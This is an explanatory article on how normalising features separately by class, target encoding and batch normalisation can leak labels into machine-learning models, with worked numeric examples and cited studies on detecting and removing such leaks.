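# Normalising features by class: how it leaks the class to a model, and how to detect and remove the leak

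## What per-class normalisation is, and how it can give the class away

Per-class normalisation is a data preparation step in machine learning that rescales each number using only rows of the same class. For example, a healthy patient's blood test is rescaled against the average for healthy patients, and a sick patient's against the average for sick patients. Researchers use it to put different groups on a common scale. But the rescaled numbers can reveal each row's class, and a model trained on them may learn little besides how to recover the class from this leak.

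One yes-or-no measurement is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose a gene variant, coded 1 if present and 0 if absent, occurs in 50% of the patients in class A and 60% of those in class B. The usual rescaling is standardisation: subtract the mean, then divide by the standard deviation. For a measurement that equals 1 in a share *p* of the patients, the mean is *p* and the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Working these out separately for each class gives:

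| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| A 0 becomes | −1 | −1.22 |
| A 1 becomes | 1 | 0.82 |

Before the rescaling, both classes contained the same two values. The best rule was to guess B for a 1 and A for a 0, which is right 55% of the time if the classes are the same size. After the rescaling, there are four values, each found in only one class, so a lookup table with four entries gets the class right every time. The extra information came from the class means and standard deviations, which can't be calculated without knowing each patient's class.

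Pooled normalisation, which uses one mean and one standard deviation for all classes, does not leak the class this way. In the same example, it turns every 0 into −1.11 and every 1 into 0.90, whatever the class, and the best guess stays at 55%.

A feature with many possible values, such as blood pressure, seldom identifies the class so clearly, and how much it reveals depends on its distribution in each class. But in a dataset with thousands of columns, one column like the gene variant is enough to give the class away.

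A *row* is one example in the dataset, here a patient, and a *feature* is one recorded property of it. The *class* is the category a row belongs to, and the *target* is what the model has to predict. Class and target may be the same (sick or healthy), or the class may be a grouping such as the hospital or the patient's sex, while the target is something else. A model learns from *training* rows. Its developers then score it on *held-out* rows, which they kept out of training to estimate how well it will do on new cases.

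### Why anyone would normalise by class

There are good reasons to normalise groups separately. Two laboratories may measure the same protein with instruments of different sensitivity, and dividing by each laboratory's own standard deviation makes the readings comparable. Sometimes the question is how a value compares with others in its group. A child's height, for example, is more informative when compared with the heights of children of the same age than with those of the whole school. A group difference can also be an unwanted artefact, as when one hospital's scanner produces brighter images than another's.

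All of these assume that the average difference between groups doesn't matter. The assumption fails when the groups differ in what they contain. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) gives a small example. A single feature follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on −2 for one outcome and +2 for the other. A model predicts the outcome from the feature's sign and is wrong about 2% of the time. Without normalisation, it stays accurate on a second group of rows where the −2 outcome is so common that the group's mean is −1.5. But shifting that mean to zero, to match the first group, moves the common outcome's centre to −0.5, and about 31% of its rows land on the wrong side of zero.

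So rescaling by group can destroy a real signal, but in the gene example it creates a false one, a fault usually called leakage.

### Leakage

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". To settle what is legitimate, it requires the modeller to state the model's goal first. A practitioner's essay, *three subtle examples of data leakage*, defines leakage more plainly as information that is used in training or evaluation but would not be available in deployment. The validation guide *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) adds that whether a column is a leak depends on the moment of prediction, the population and the intended use, so the same column can be a leak in one project and a fair input in another.

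No single formal definition has won general acceptance, as Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, point out. Their own notation happens to suit per-class normalisation well. They distinguish a value that someone observed, *x* = *v*, from a value that someone assigned during processing, *x* ← *v*. "Indirect label leakage" is their term for a feature whose assigned value depends on the label, which is their word for the target. Per-class standardisation by the target has exactly this shape:

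*x* ← (*x* − *μ*<sub>y</sub>) / *σ*<sub>y</sub>

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation and the subscript *y* is the row's own label. Their formula makes the assigned value a function of the label alone. Here the original measurement enters too, but the label still has to be known before anyone can do the arithmetic.

To test how such a feature affects a score, Apicella and colleagues built an artificial two-class problem and added a meaningless column. They drew its values from one distribution per class and moved the two distributions apart in steps. A small neural network's accuracy rose as the gap grew. They also cite a model that predicted the risk of hypertension from health records. Several of its most influential inputs were common drugs for treating hypertension, so the records in effect already showed the diagnosis.

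Leakage in general is common. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their running list (Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*) had 648 papers in 30 fields after its May 2024 update. These totals cover only known cases, gathered from 41 papers written to find errors, so they don't show what share of all research has leakage. Most entries involve poor separation of training and held-out rows. Seven of the 41 papers list "illegitimate features", which are inputs that stand in for the outcome. Normalising by the target belongs in this category.

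Per-class normalisation is easily confused with a better-known mistake, computing one pooled mean and standard deviation over training and held-out rows together. Textbooks rightly warn against pooling, but it uses no labels and seems to do little damage. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, ran 600 paired comparisons of a clean pipeline with a leaky one, on eight datasets with three kinds of model. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive above a random negative (0.5 is guessing, 1.0 is perfect). Pooled scaling changed AUROC by −0.01 percentage points on average. Two steps that used the held-out labels inflated it. Choosing features using all the labels added 1.93 points, and target encoding, which replaces a category such as a postcode with the average target of its rows, added 2.42. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047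 datasets, also found a very small effect (0.08 standard deviations) for principal component analysis, another step that ignores labels.

Sharma did not test per-class normalisation, but there is reason to expect it to inflate AUROC by more than two points. In target encoding, a held-out row's own label is one of several that go into an average, so its influence shrinks as the category grows. Sharma measured an inflation of 5.87 points with about two rows per category and 0.61 with fifty. In per-class normalisation, the row's label decides which mean and standard deviation apply to it, and that choice is just as visible with a million rows as with a hundred. In the gene example, more data only makes the four values steadier.

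### From a leak to a shortcut

A model may use a leak as a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data, and on held-out data of the same origin, but fails under other conditions. In the paper's toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons. All the stars in the training images are at the top right or bottom left, and all the moons are in the other two corners, so the network learns to classify them by position. It still does well on held-out images with the same layout, but does no better than guessing when the shapes are moved.

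Their medical example is a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia rates differ between hospitals.

A similar problem can affect software that screens prompts sent to AI systems. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using a language model's internal activations as features. Of the 17 datasets in the final comparison, six held only malicious prompts and five held only harmless ones, so anything that identified one of those eleven datasets also gave away the class. A separate classifier identified the dataset 96.6% of the time. The malicious-prompt classifier reached an AUROC of 0.996 when its training data included prompts from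 every dataset, but only 0.912 when Fomin held out whole datasets in turn. Fomin does not attribute the whole drop to shortcuts, because deleting the 14 features that looked most like shortcuts moved the score by only 0.1 points, and a gap remained among datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. The classifier could have relied on dataset identity, but how much it did so is still unknown.

Leakage is a fault in the data or the pipeline that a careful reader can find in the code before anyone trains a model, whereas a shortcut is something a trained model has learned. Either can occur without the other. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows by the grass under them, which is a shortcut without leakage because the grass is a legitimate part of the photograph. Conversely, the data may contain a class tag that the model does not use. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie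 and colleagues, 2026) explains, for classifiers of encrypted network traffic, that a feature must depend statistically on the label before a model can exploit it as a shortcut, but that this dependence alone does not prove that the model exploits it.

Normalisation can leak the class even when its formula doesn't use labels, and a network can learn to use the leak as a shortcut. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) reviews an example. Many image networks contain layers that standardise the network's internal values, using the mean and standard deviation of all the images processed together in one training step. In the experiment, labels determined which images were grouped, with each set of 32 holding exactly two from each of 16 classes. Every image therefore had one partner with the same label, which affected the shared statistics, and the network could use this to lower its training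 error. Shuffling the samples before normalisation weakens the link between the labels and the shared statistics.

### When revealing the class does harm

Whether a class tag matters depends on what the class is for. Take a project that predicts pneumonia from X-rays collected at two hospitals.

**The class is the target.** Suppose the team standardises each image feature separately for patients with and without pneumonia. This always does harm. If they do it to the whole dataset before setting held-out rows aside, the held-out score can be perfect, but nobody can standardise a new patient's features the same way without already knowing the diagnosis. Critics said a well-known attempt to diagnose cancers from microbial DNA had this flaw. If the team instead normalises only the training rows by class and uses statistics pooled across classes for new rows, the failure shows up sooner. In the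 gene example, a model that has memorised the four values now receives −1.11 and 0.90. If it picks the class with the nearest memorised value, it classifies every 0 as A and every 1 as B, and its accuracy drops from 100% to 55%.

Processing data by target does not always make a model look better than it is, which makes the problem harder to spot. The essay on subtle leaks describes contractors who had to predict auction prices for a client interested only in lots below $1,000. They removed every more expensive lot from the data, which they could do only because they already knew the prices. A model trained on the remaining lots tends to predict too low near the cutoff. But the contractors tested theirs on data that also lacked the more expensive lots, where it appeared to predict too high, so they tried to correct it in the wrong direction.

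**The class is a grouping known at prediction time.** Suppose the team normalises by hospital instead, and both hospitals have the same rate of pneumonia. Every new scan arrives with its hospital attached, so the team could have given the model the hospital's name as another column, and there is no leak under Kaufman and colleagues' definition. Revealing the hospital is mostly harmless. Revealing a grouping becomes a problem if the model is not supposed to use it, as with sex or ethnicity in hiring, particularly if somebody has normalised by group believing that this removes the group from the data. The gene example shows that normalising by group can instead reveal the group. Scans from a third hospital are also a problem, because the team has no mean or standard deviation for that hospital.

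**The class is a grouping correlated with the target.** Suppose 10% of the patients at one hospital have pneumonia and 40% at another, with equally many patients at each. A model that uses only the hospital tag, and scores every patient at the second hospital higher, gets an AUROC of 0.70. Within either hospital its AUROC is 0.5. The tag is available at prediction time and carries information about the target, so whether its use is legitimate depends on what the model is for. Apicella and colleagues discuss a medical competition in which patient ID numbers predicted malignancy, possibly because the numbers were related to region or demography. They argue that using such a number may be justified in a tool meant to take local disease rates into account. But the number is a shortcut if the tool is meant to recognise disease in the scan itself at hospitals outside its training data, and per-class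 normalisation can encode that shortcut in the features even after someone has deleted the ID column.

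## Tracing which statistics depend on the class

Rescaled values seldom show how they were calculated, so the search for a leak starts in the code that produced them. The search is for *fitted numbers*, which the pipeline calculates from data and then uses to change other data. Examples include means, standard deviations, the medians used to fill in missing values, outlier cutoffs, and the average target for a postcode. A list of selected features also counts, because it is also derived from data.

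Write them all down, and ask three things about each:

1. Which rows did the pipeline compute it from, and did it use their targets?
2. Does the pipeline need a row's class to choose the right number for that row?
3. If it does, will anyone know the class of a new row at the moment of prediction?

Here is how some common cases come out for a model that predicts a diagnosis.

| Fitted number | Source rows | Class needed to choose it? | Verdict |
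|---|---|---|---|
| One mean for all patients | Training rows | No | Safe |
| One mean for all patients | All rows, before the split | No | Unsafe, though the damage is usually small |
| One mean per diagnosis | Training rows | Yes, and nobody has it for a new patient | Unsafe |
| One mean per hospital | Training rows | Yes, and it arrives with the patient | Conditional |
| Average target per postcode | Training rows, with the row's own target | No | Unsafe |
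| One mean per training step of a neural network | Rows that the network processes together | Only if labels decided which rows go together | Conditional |

Whether the hospital mean is acceptable depends on what the model is for and whether it will ever be used for a hospital that has no mean. Apicella and colleagues describe another condition. In transductive learning, a project only makes predictions for a fixed set of rows that it already holds, and some practices that usually count as leakage are legitimate. For example, a museum that wants to date 300 undated coins in its own store can standardise all its coins together, dated and undated, because it will never use the model on any others. It still can't use a mean per period, because it doesn't know which periods the 300 coins belong to.

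The list has to include statistics computed before the code at hand runs. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *Rescaling and other forms of unsupervised preprocessing introduce bias into cross-validation*, point out that data have often gone through several stages of processing before an analyst receives them. If a column arrives already centred on zero, someone has to find out which rows were used to compute the mean. In Python, the line to search for is one that groups a table by some column and then standardises within each group. If that column is the class, the means and standard deviations depend on the class.

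Software can do part of this tracing. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* describes a tool by Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković (2025) that follows data through notebook code and tracks whether they belong to the training or held-out partition. It reaches 93% precision. But a tool that checked only partition membership would not flag a mean per diagnosis computed from training rows, even though that mean depends on the class. Apicella and colleagues make a related criticism of a study that detected leakage in about 30% of 100,000 publicly available programs. They say it judged the code without considering the task, so it may have flagged patterns that were legitimate in context.

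### Two faults with the same name

The term "normalisation leakage" covers two faults. Most guides to leakage give one rule, which is to split the data first and then fit every step on the training rows alone. This rule is sound, but it prevents only one of the faults.

That fault is pooled standardisation before the split. The held-out rows help to set the mean and standard deviation, so after rescaling, their distribution differs slightly from that of new rows rescaled the same way. This leaks information about the held-out features. For a long time, statisticians widely regarded such label-free steps as harmless.

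Moscovich and Rosset showed that preprocessing that ignores the target can still bias the estimated error, in either direction, if it is done before rows are held out. In one of their examples, an analyst merges rare categories before setting rows aside. Suppose there are 20 equally common categories, each with its own typical target value, and no noise. The analyst has 20 training rows and one held-out row, and merges all the categories that appear only once among the 21. The model predicts the training average for an unmerged category and zero for a merged one. The held-out row counts towards its own category, so that category stays unmerged if just one training row matches. A new row isn't counted, so its category needs two matching rows among the 21. Their formulas give a mean squared error of 0.36 on the held-out row, against a true error of 0.72 on new rows. With 200 training rows,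 the difference nearly disappears.

Rescaling before the split can also make a model look worse than it is. Moscovich and Rosset proved this for the Lasso, a form of linear regression that shrinks coefficients and sets small ones to zero, assuming no noise and uncorrelated features. A simulation with five features matched the proof, but one with 10,000 features did not follow the same pattern. The bias shrinks towards zero as the training data grow.

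Moscovich and Rosset looked at 20 papers published in *Science* between January 2017 and July 2018 that tested a model by cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn. Seven appeared to have preprocessed the whole dataset first, and two of those had standardised their features.

*Model validation in machine learning* illustrates the leak with a worked scenario, but it fixes the counts of right and wrong answers in advance, so its accuracies are not evidence of the leak's size. The scenario has 240 rows in four batches of 60, where a batch is a group of samples measured together. Each batch has its own feature means and its own mix of classes, from 45 negatives and 15 positives in one to the reverse in another. The preset accuracy is 88.3% with pooled standardisation before cross-validation and 82.5% with standardisation inside each training fold. A gap of 5.8 points would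 be surprising in practice, because each training fold contains 216 of the 240 rows, so its means can't be far from the pooled ones.

Measured effects are much smaller. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* compared the two pipelines on 2,047 datasets and found an average change in AUROC of 0.000 for both logistic regression and random forests. Even in datasets cut to 50 rows, the inflation was only about 0.005. These were ordinary tables of independent rows, so the effect could be larger in strongly batched data like the tutorial's. Pooled standardisation before a split is still worth fixing because the fix takes almost no work, but this leak is unlikely to explain a suspiciously good score.

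Per-class standardisation leaks the label when the code looks up a row's class to choose its statistics, even if no held-out row contributed to them. In the gene example, suppose the team follows the rule to the letter, splitting first and computing each class's statistics from training rows alone. The first held-out patient has the variant, so the raw value is 1. To standardise it, the code has to look up the patient's class. The result is 0.82 if the patient is in B and 1 if the patient is in A. The model has learned from the training rows that 0.82 occurs only in class B, so it classifies this patient and every other held-out patient correctly.

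The three-step procedure that Moscovich and Rosset recommend helps to show what went wrong:

1. Learn a transformation from the training rows.
2. Transform the training features and fit the model to them.
3. Apply the same transformation to the held-out features and score the predictions.

In their notation, a transformation takes features as input and returns features. They call it supervised if it was built using labels, as when an analyst selects features by how well they predict the target. Once built, even a supervised transformation can run on a new row without a label. Per-class standardisation by the target can't, because it needs the label as input along with the features. Choosing carefully which rows supply the statistics therefore doesn't remove the leak, and moving the step inside cross-validation reproduces the perfect score in every fold. The quickest check is to read the inputs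 of the function that prepares new rows. If the target is among them, nobody can use the pipeline to predict it.

Sharma proposes auditing what information from the held-out rows can reach the features or the model, and how directly, which is a broader check than whether preprocessing came before the split. A pooled mean lets through a small share of an average, while a per-class mean lets through the label itself.

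### Target encoding, and why leaving a row out is not enough

Target encoding replaces a value such as a postcode with the average target of the rows that share it. Encoding a new row requires only its postcode, not its class. The leak happens earlier, when a row's own target is included in the average that replaces its postcode.

*CatBoost* (Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example. Suppose every training row has a unique category, such as a user ID, and the categories are unrelated to a yes-or-no target. Each category's "average" is then just its one row's target, perhaps pulled a little towards a default value, so a single threshold on it classifies the training rows perfectly. Every new row has an unseen ID and gets the default value, so the model predicts the same class for all of them and its accuracy is 50%.

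An obvious repair is to average over the *other* rows in the category. This is leave-one-out encoding, and Prokhorenkova and colleagues showed that it still leaks. Take a category with 10 training rows, of which 5 are positive:

| Row's own target | Positives among the other 9 rows | Encoded value |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| Negative | 5 | 5/9 = 0.56 |

A threshold at 0.5 separates the two groups perfectly, with the positives below it. All 10 rows share the same category, so the category itself cannot distinguish them. The leak occurs because every row starts from the same total of five positives. If only four remain when a row is left out, that row must have been positive.

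More data doesn't fix this. In a category with *n* rows, the two values lie 1/(*n* − 1) apart. With a million rows the gap is about a millionth, but a decision tree can still split between the values because it chooses its thresholds from the data. A new row has no target to leave out, so in the example it gets 5/10 whatever its true class, and the rule that was perfect on the training rows can't distinguish one new row from another.

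Like per-class standardisation by training statistics, leave-one-out encoding in this example computes every number from training rows. But it leaks the class only into the training rows, so the model scores poorly on held-out rows. Applying per-class standardisation to the held-out rows leaks the class into those too, which makes the held-out score look excellent.

Sharma's estimate that target encoding on the full dataset inflates AUROC by 2.42 points may be too high, because the "clean" pipeline in that comparison used leave-one-out encoding for its training rows. Its held-out scores were not inflated, but they could be too low if the encoding misled the model. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* found an inflation of 2.1 points on 1,208 datasets with categorical features, so Sharma's figure is at least of a plausible size.

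**Ordered encoding.** CatBoost, a widely used library for models built from many decision trees, avoids the common total by putting the training rows in a random order. Each row's value depends only on the rows before it. The library's documentation works through an example with musical genres (CatBoost's *Transforming categorical features to numerical features*), where the value is the number of earlier positives in the same genre plus 0.05, divided by the number of earlier rows in the genre plus 1. These are the four rock rows, in their shuffled order:

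| Own target | Earlier rock rows | Positives among them | Encoded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05/1 = 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.05/3 = 0.35 |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 2.05/4 = 0.5125 |

The positives have 0.025 and 0.35, the negatives 0.05 and 0.5125, and no single threshold separates them. Each row has a different history, so a model has no shared total from which to work out the missing target. A new rock row comes after all the training rows and gets 2.05/5 = 0.41.

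Ordered encoding is noisy for the first few rows, because they have almost no earlier rows to average. CatBoost reduces this noise by using several random orders at different steps of training. Prokhorenkova and colleagues compared the encodings on eight datasets by log loss, a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes heavily. Relative to ordered encoding, the plain average raised log loss by 1.1% to 57%, and leave-one-out raised it by 1.6% to 27%. Leave-one-out usually did better than the plain average. The exception was the Adult dataset, where leave-one-out raised the loss by 5.5% and the plain average by 1.1%. Every category in Adult is common, so a row's own target has little effect on the plain average, but this does not prevent the subtraction trick from working on leave-one-out.

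Another remedy, cross-fitting, splits the training rows into a few folds and encodes each fold with averages from the other folds. *TabPrep* (2026), a set of feature-preparation methods for tabular data, and the Python library scikit-learn both do this. An example in scikit-learn's documentation, *Target Encoder’s Internal Cross fitting*, has 50,000 rows and three categorical features. Only one feature is informative, and one of the other two has nearly as many categories as there are rows. With cross-fitting, a linear model explains 80% of the variance in the training targets and 79% in the held-out ones. Without it, the figures are 86% and 63%, because the model puts weight on the uninformative features.

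Cross-fitting weakens the subtraction trick but doesn't eliminate it. If the 10 rows from before are split into five folds of two, with one positive and one negative in each, every row gets 4/8 and nothing leaks. But rows in a fold with two positives get 3/8 and rows in a fold with two negatives get 5/8, which leaks the class. Leave-one-out encoding is cross-fitting with one row per fold, which is the worst case, so a few large folds are safer than many small ones.

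In scikit-learn, `fit_transform` uses cross-fitting on the training rows. Calling `fit` and then `transform` on the same rows looks equivalent but skips the cross-fitting, so anyone tracing a pipeline has to check which of the two it calls.

### Batch normalisation in neural networks

In the cases so far, someone reading the code could find the line where a class or a target enters. That line is harder to find with *batch normalisation*, in which the network layers mentioned earlier standardise values across all the images in one training step.

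The images in one training step form a *minibatch*, and the layer's output for each image depends partly on the others. When the trained network is in use, there may be no minibatch, and the layer switches to fixed statistics estimated from the training data.

Batch normalisation becomes per-class normalisation when every minibatch contains a single class, because the layer then rescales each class by its own statistics. This happens, for example, when a program reads images folder by folder, with one folder per class, and doesn't shuffle them. Given the raw values from the gene example, the layer would produce roughly the same four values that reveal the class.

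Less extreme patterns also leak the class. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* describes an experiment on the image collection ImageNet in which each training minibatch contained two images from each of 16 classes. The network predicted well on validation images when their minibatches had the same two-per-class pattern. When the minibatches were random, or the layer used its fixed statistics, it showed severe overfitting because it had learned to rely on a second image of the same class that was no longer there. Normalising over 16 images at a time, all from different classes, removes the pattern.

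The review also describes a case that arises in normal use, with Mask R-CNN, a network that finds and outlines objects in photographs. Its second stage examines many candidate regions, and regions from one photograph have a lot in common. If each graphics processor (GPU) handles one photograph and computes its own normalisation statistics, those statistics come only from regions of that photograph. The table gives the quality of the resulting boxes as average precision, where higher is better. In each case, the trained network used its fixed statistics.

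| Normalisation in the second stage | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Within each GPU, one photograph per GPU | 30.7 |
| Within each GPU, two photographs per GPU | 40.1 |
| Within each GPU, one photograph per GPU, regions shuffled between GPUs | 41.7 |
| Across all GPUs together | 41.7 |
| None | 41.1 |

Shuffling gained 11 points. Without it, the model scored far below the 41.1 it reached with the layer removed. The layer leaked information about neighbouring regions rather than a class label, but the leak took the same route, through shared statistics.

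These results date from 2021, when the remedies were already in use. They were especially common in contrastive learning, which trains a network to pick out the matching image from a group, so the other members of the minibatch serve as part of the label. One method, MoCo, shuffles samples between minibatches, and two others, SimCLR and BYOL, compute the statistics across all GPUs. Another option is layer normalisation, which standardises the values within a single example and so cannot leak information from other rows. Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, normally use layer normalisation or a close variant.

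Some image networks still use batch normalisation, and standard implementations compute its training statistics separately on each GPU. For these networks, the list of fitted numbers should be accompanied by the code that forms the minibatches. If that code sorts by label, balances the classes or keeps related samples together, the minibatch means may carry information about the class, so the person tracing the pipeline should find out which rows share a mean on each GPU.

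## Calculating how much of the class a normalised value reveals

Tracing a pipeline shows whether a row's class is used to calculate its normalised value. How much that value reveals about the class depends on the data. For a single feature, anyone who knows its distribution in each class can calculate the amount exactly.

Let *X* be a feature's raw value, *C* the row's class and *Z* the value after per-class standardisation. The earlier formula for standardising by the target then applies to any class:

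*Z* = (*X* − *μ*<sub>C</sub>) / *σ*<sub>C</sub>

The aim is to find out how well someone who sees only *Z* could name *C*.

Two measures are useful here. *Best-guess accuracy* is the highest accuracy any classifier could reach from the given values. For two equally common classes, take each possible value, note its probability in whichever class has more of it, add these up and halve the total. *Mutual information* is how much knowing the value reduces uncertainty about the class, in bits:

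*I*(*C*; *Z*) = Σ *p*(*c*, *z*) log₂ [ *p*(*c*, *z*) / (*p*(*c*) *p*(*z*)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of class and value. It is 0 if value and class are unrelated. Its maximum is 1 bit for two equally common classes and 5 bits for 32. In the gene example, per-class standardisation raises the information from 0.007 bits to 1 bit.

Accuracy is easier to understand, but it can miss a leak when one class is rare. Suppose 95% of rows belong to class A and the rest to class B. Always guessing A is right 95% of the time. If a value raises a row's chance of being in B from 5% to 40%, the best guess is still A, so accuracy stays the same while mutual information goes up.

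### Which steps can add information

A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits what preprocessing can do. If *T* is any function of *X* alone, then

*I*(*C*; *T*(*X*)) ≤ *I*(*C*; *X*)

A step that ignores the class therefore cannot increase the information a row contains about it. Pooled standardisation ignores the class and leaves this information unchanged, because anyone with the mean and standard deviation can recover *X*. Per-class standardisation uses *C* as well as *X*, so the theorem doesn't cover it. *Z* can contain less information about the class than *X* did, or more, and may even be enough to identify the class with certainty.

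Two conditions of the theorem matter in practice. First, "the row" must include every column the step uses. If a team normalises measurements by hospital to predict pneumonia, the result can't contain more information about pneumonia than the measurements and the hospital's name together, but it can easily contain more than the measurements alone. Second, the function must be fixed without using the row's own class. Target encoding breaks this condition when a row's own target is included in its average.

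A higher score after preprocessing does not prove a leak, because the theorem is about the best possible classifier, and a real model may do better after a harmless step that makes an existing pattern easier to learn. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022), in *Confound-Leakage*, call this "information-reveal". They studied confound regression, which removes from each feature the part that a linear regression predicts from an unwanted variable. If that variable has two categories, confound regression subtracts each category's mean, so it is per-class normalisation without the division.

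### Features on a continuous scale

Suppose blood pressure follows a bell curve in both healthy and sick patients, with means of 120 and 140 respectively and a standard deviation of 10 in each group. A cutoff at 130 classifies 84% of patients correctly, and the raw value carries about 0.49 bits of information about the class. Per-class standardisation turns both groups into the same bell curve, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The best guess is now right 50% of the time, and the value carries 0 bits.

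This happens whenever the classes differ only in *location and scale*, that is, when one distribution is a shifted and stretched copy of the other. In that case *X* = *μ*<sub>C</sub> + *σ*<sub>C</sub>*E*, where *E* has the same distribution in every class. That distribution doesn't have to be a bell curve. Putting this expression for *X* into the formula for *Z* leaves just *E*, which is independent of the class, so nothing leaks. But the normalisation has erased a real difference between healthy and sick patients that a model could have used.

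If the distributions have different shapes, *Z* still depends on the class, and it can reveal much more than *X* did. A few extreme values are enough to cause this. Suppose the level of a blood protein is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in healthy patients and in 90% of sick patients, but is 10 in the other 10% of sick patients. In the raw data, only a level of 10 identifies a patient as sick, so the best guess is right 55% of the time.

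Those few 10s raise the sick patients' mean to 1.45 and their standard deviation to 2.86, against 0.50 and 0.29 for the healthy. Per-class standardisation then has this effect:

| Patients | Raw level | Normalised level |
|---|---|---|
| All healthy patients | 0 to 1 | −1.73 to 1.73 |
| 90% of sick patients | 0 to 1 | −0.51 to −0.16 |
| 10% of sick patients | 10 | 2.99 |

Most of the sick patients now sit in a narrow band that contains only 10% of the healthy ones. Guessing "sick" inside the band and at 2.99, and "healthy" everywhere else, is right 95% of the time. The information about the class has risen from 0.05 to 0.76 bits. Almost all of the gain comes from patients whose raw levels didn't help tell sick from healthy.

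*Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar effect in simulated data, using a feature with two peaks in one group. Subtracting the group means moved the other group's values into the gap between the peaks. This removed the linear relationship between feature and grouping, as intended, but a model could still tell the groups apart by checking whether a value fell in the gap.

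### Ratings, counts and rounded measurements

A leak is much harder to avoid when a feature has only a few possible values. For example, a rating from 1 to 5 might have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.095 in class A, and a mean of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 1.1 in class B.

| Rating | Share of class A | Share of class B | Normalised in A | Normalised in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | −1.826 | −2.455 |
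| 2 | 20% | 10% | −0.913 | −1.545 |
| 3 | 40% | 20% | 0 | −0.636 |
| 4 | 20% | 40% | 0.913 | 0.273 |
| 5 | 10% | 25% | 1.826 | 1.182 |

With the raw ratings, the best rule is to guess A for 1, 2 or 3 and B for 4 or 5. This is right for 70% of A and 65% of B, so its accuracy is 67.5% if the classes are equally common. The raw rating carries 0.09 bits of information about the class.

The ten normalised values are all different, so each occurs in only one class. A lookup table with ten entries is therefore right 100% of the time, and the normalised rating gives the full 1 bit of information about the class. Sorted from lowest to highest, the values alternate between the classes, starting with B. A single threshold can't separate them, and some learning algorithms would miss the pattern, but any algorithm that can use enough thresholds can recover the class.

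If class B were an exact copy of class A moved up by one point, both would have the same five normalised values. If the two classes had the same mean and standard deviation, *Z* would reveal no more than *X*. But pipelines compute the mean and standard deviation from actual rows, and the results are almost never exactly equal across classes, even when the feature has nothing to do with the class. Suppose 500 of 1,000 rows in class A have a gene variant, and 501 of 1,000 in class B. A 1 becomes 1.000 in A and 0.998 in B. This difference of one row is due to chance, but it is enough to reveal the class of every row. Hamdan and colleagues started from a perfectly balanced yes-or-no feature, which leaked nothing, and swapped two values in each fold. This raised a decision tree's AUROC from 0.5 to 1.0.

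Many features that are continuous in nature are discrete by the time they reach a dataset, because somebody rounded them. Clinics record blood pressure in whole millimetres of mercury. Suppose the class means are 128.4 and 131.7, and the pipeline only subtracts them:

| Recorded pressure | Minus the mean of A | Minus the mean of B |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1.6 | −1.7 |
| 131 | 2.6 | −0.7 |
| 132 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
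| 133 | 4.6 | 1.3 |

Positive values end in .6 in class A and .3 in class B, and negative values end in .4 in class A and .7 in class B. The decimal therefore identifies the class, although the original readings were whole numbers. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the pattern harder to see but doesn't remove it. So blood pressure with a bell-shaped distribution, which leaked nothing in the continuous calculation, does leak the class once it is rounded. A lookup table works only if the same values recur in new rows, so the risk is greatest for coarse measurements and fades when a feature has so many decimals that values rarely repeat.

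Rounding also leaks a numeric target. Hamdan and colleagues generated a random target and a random bell-shaped feature, then used confound regression to remove the target from the feature. A decision tree could not predict the target from the result. When they rounded the feature first, the tree explained 70% of the target's variance. They do not spell out the arithmetic, but the leak probably arises because the regression subtracts *a* + *b* × target from each value. A feature rounded to one decimal place is always a multiple of 0.1, so any deviation from a multiple of 0.1 must come from the subtraction. If *b* is small, that deviation gives the target.

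Limited precision is common. Hamdan and colleagues list age in years, questionnaires and transcriptomic data, which measure the activity of genes.

### Other ways to recover the class

Even a mostly continuous feature may have one value that occurs in many rows. Often this value is zero, for example because the laboratory did not detect a microbe or the patient never took a drug. Per-class standardisation turns every zero into −*μ*<sub>C</sub>/*σ*<sub>C</sub>, a different constant in each class. Zero becomes −0.5 in a class with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, and −0.6 in a class with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 5. Suppose the two classes are equally common and 70% of the values in each are zero. In the raw data the zeros do not distinguish the classes, so the best guess from this feature is right at most 65% of the time, even if the other values identify the class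 perfectly. After normalisation the zeros alone identify the class of 70% of rows, and guessing on the rest brings the accuracy to at least 85%.

Any repeated value works like this, including a detection limit or a constant used to fill in missing values before normalising. If every row of a class has the same value, the standard deviation for that class is zero and the division is impossible. Software then usually outputs 0 or a missing value, which can itself become a class tag if the feature varies in the other class.

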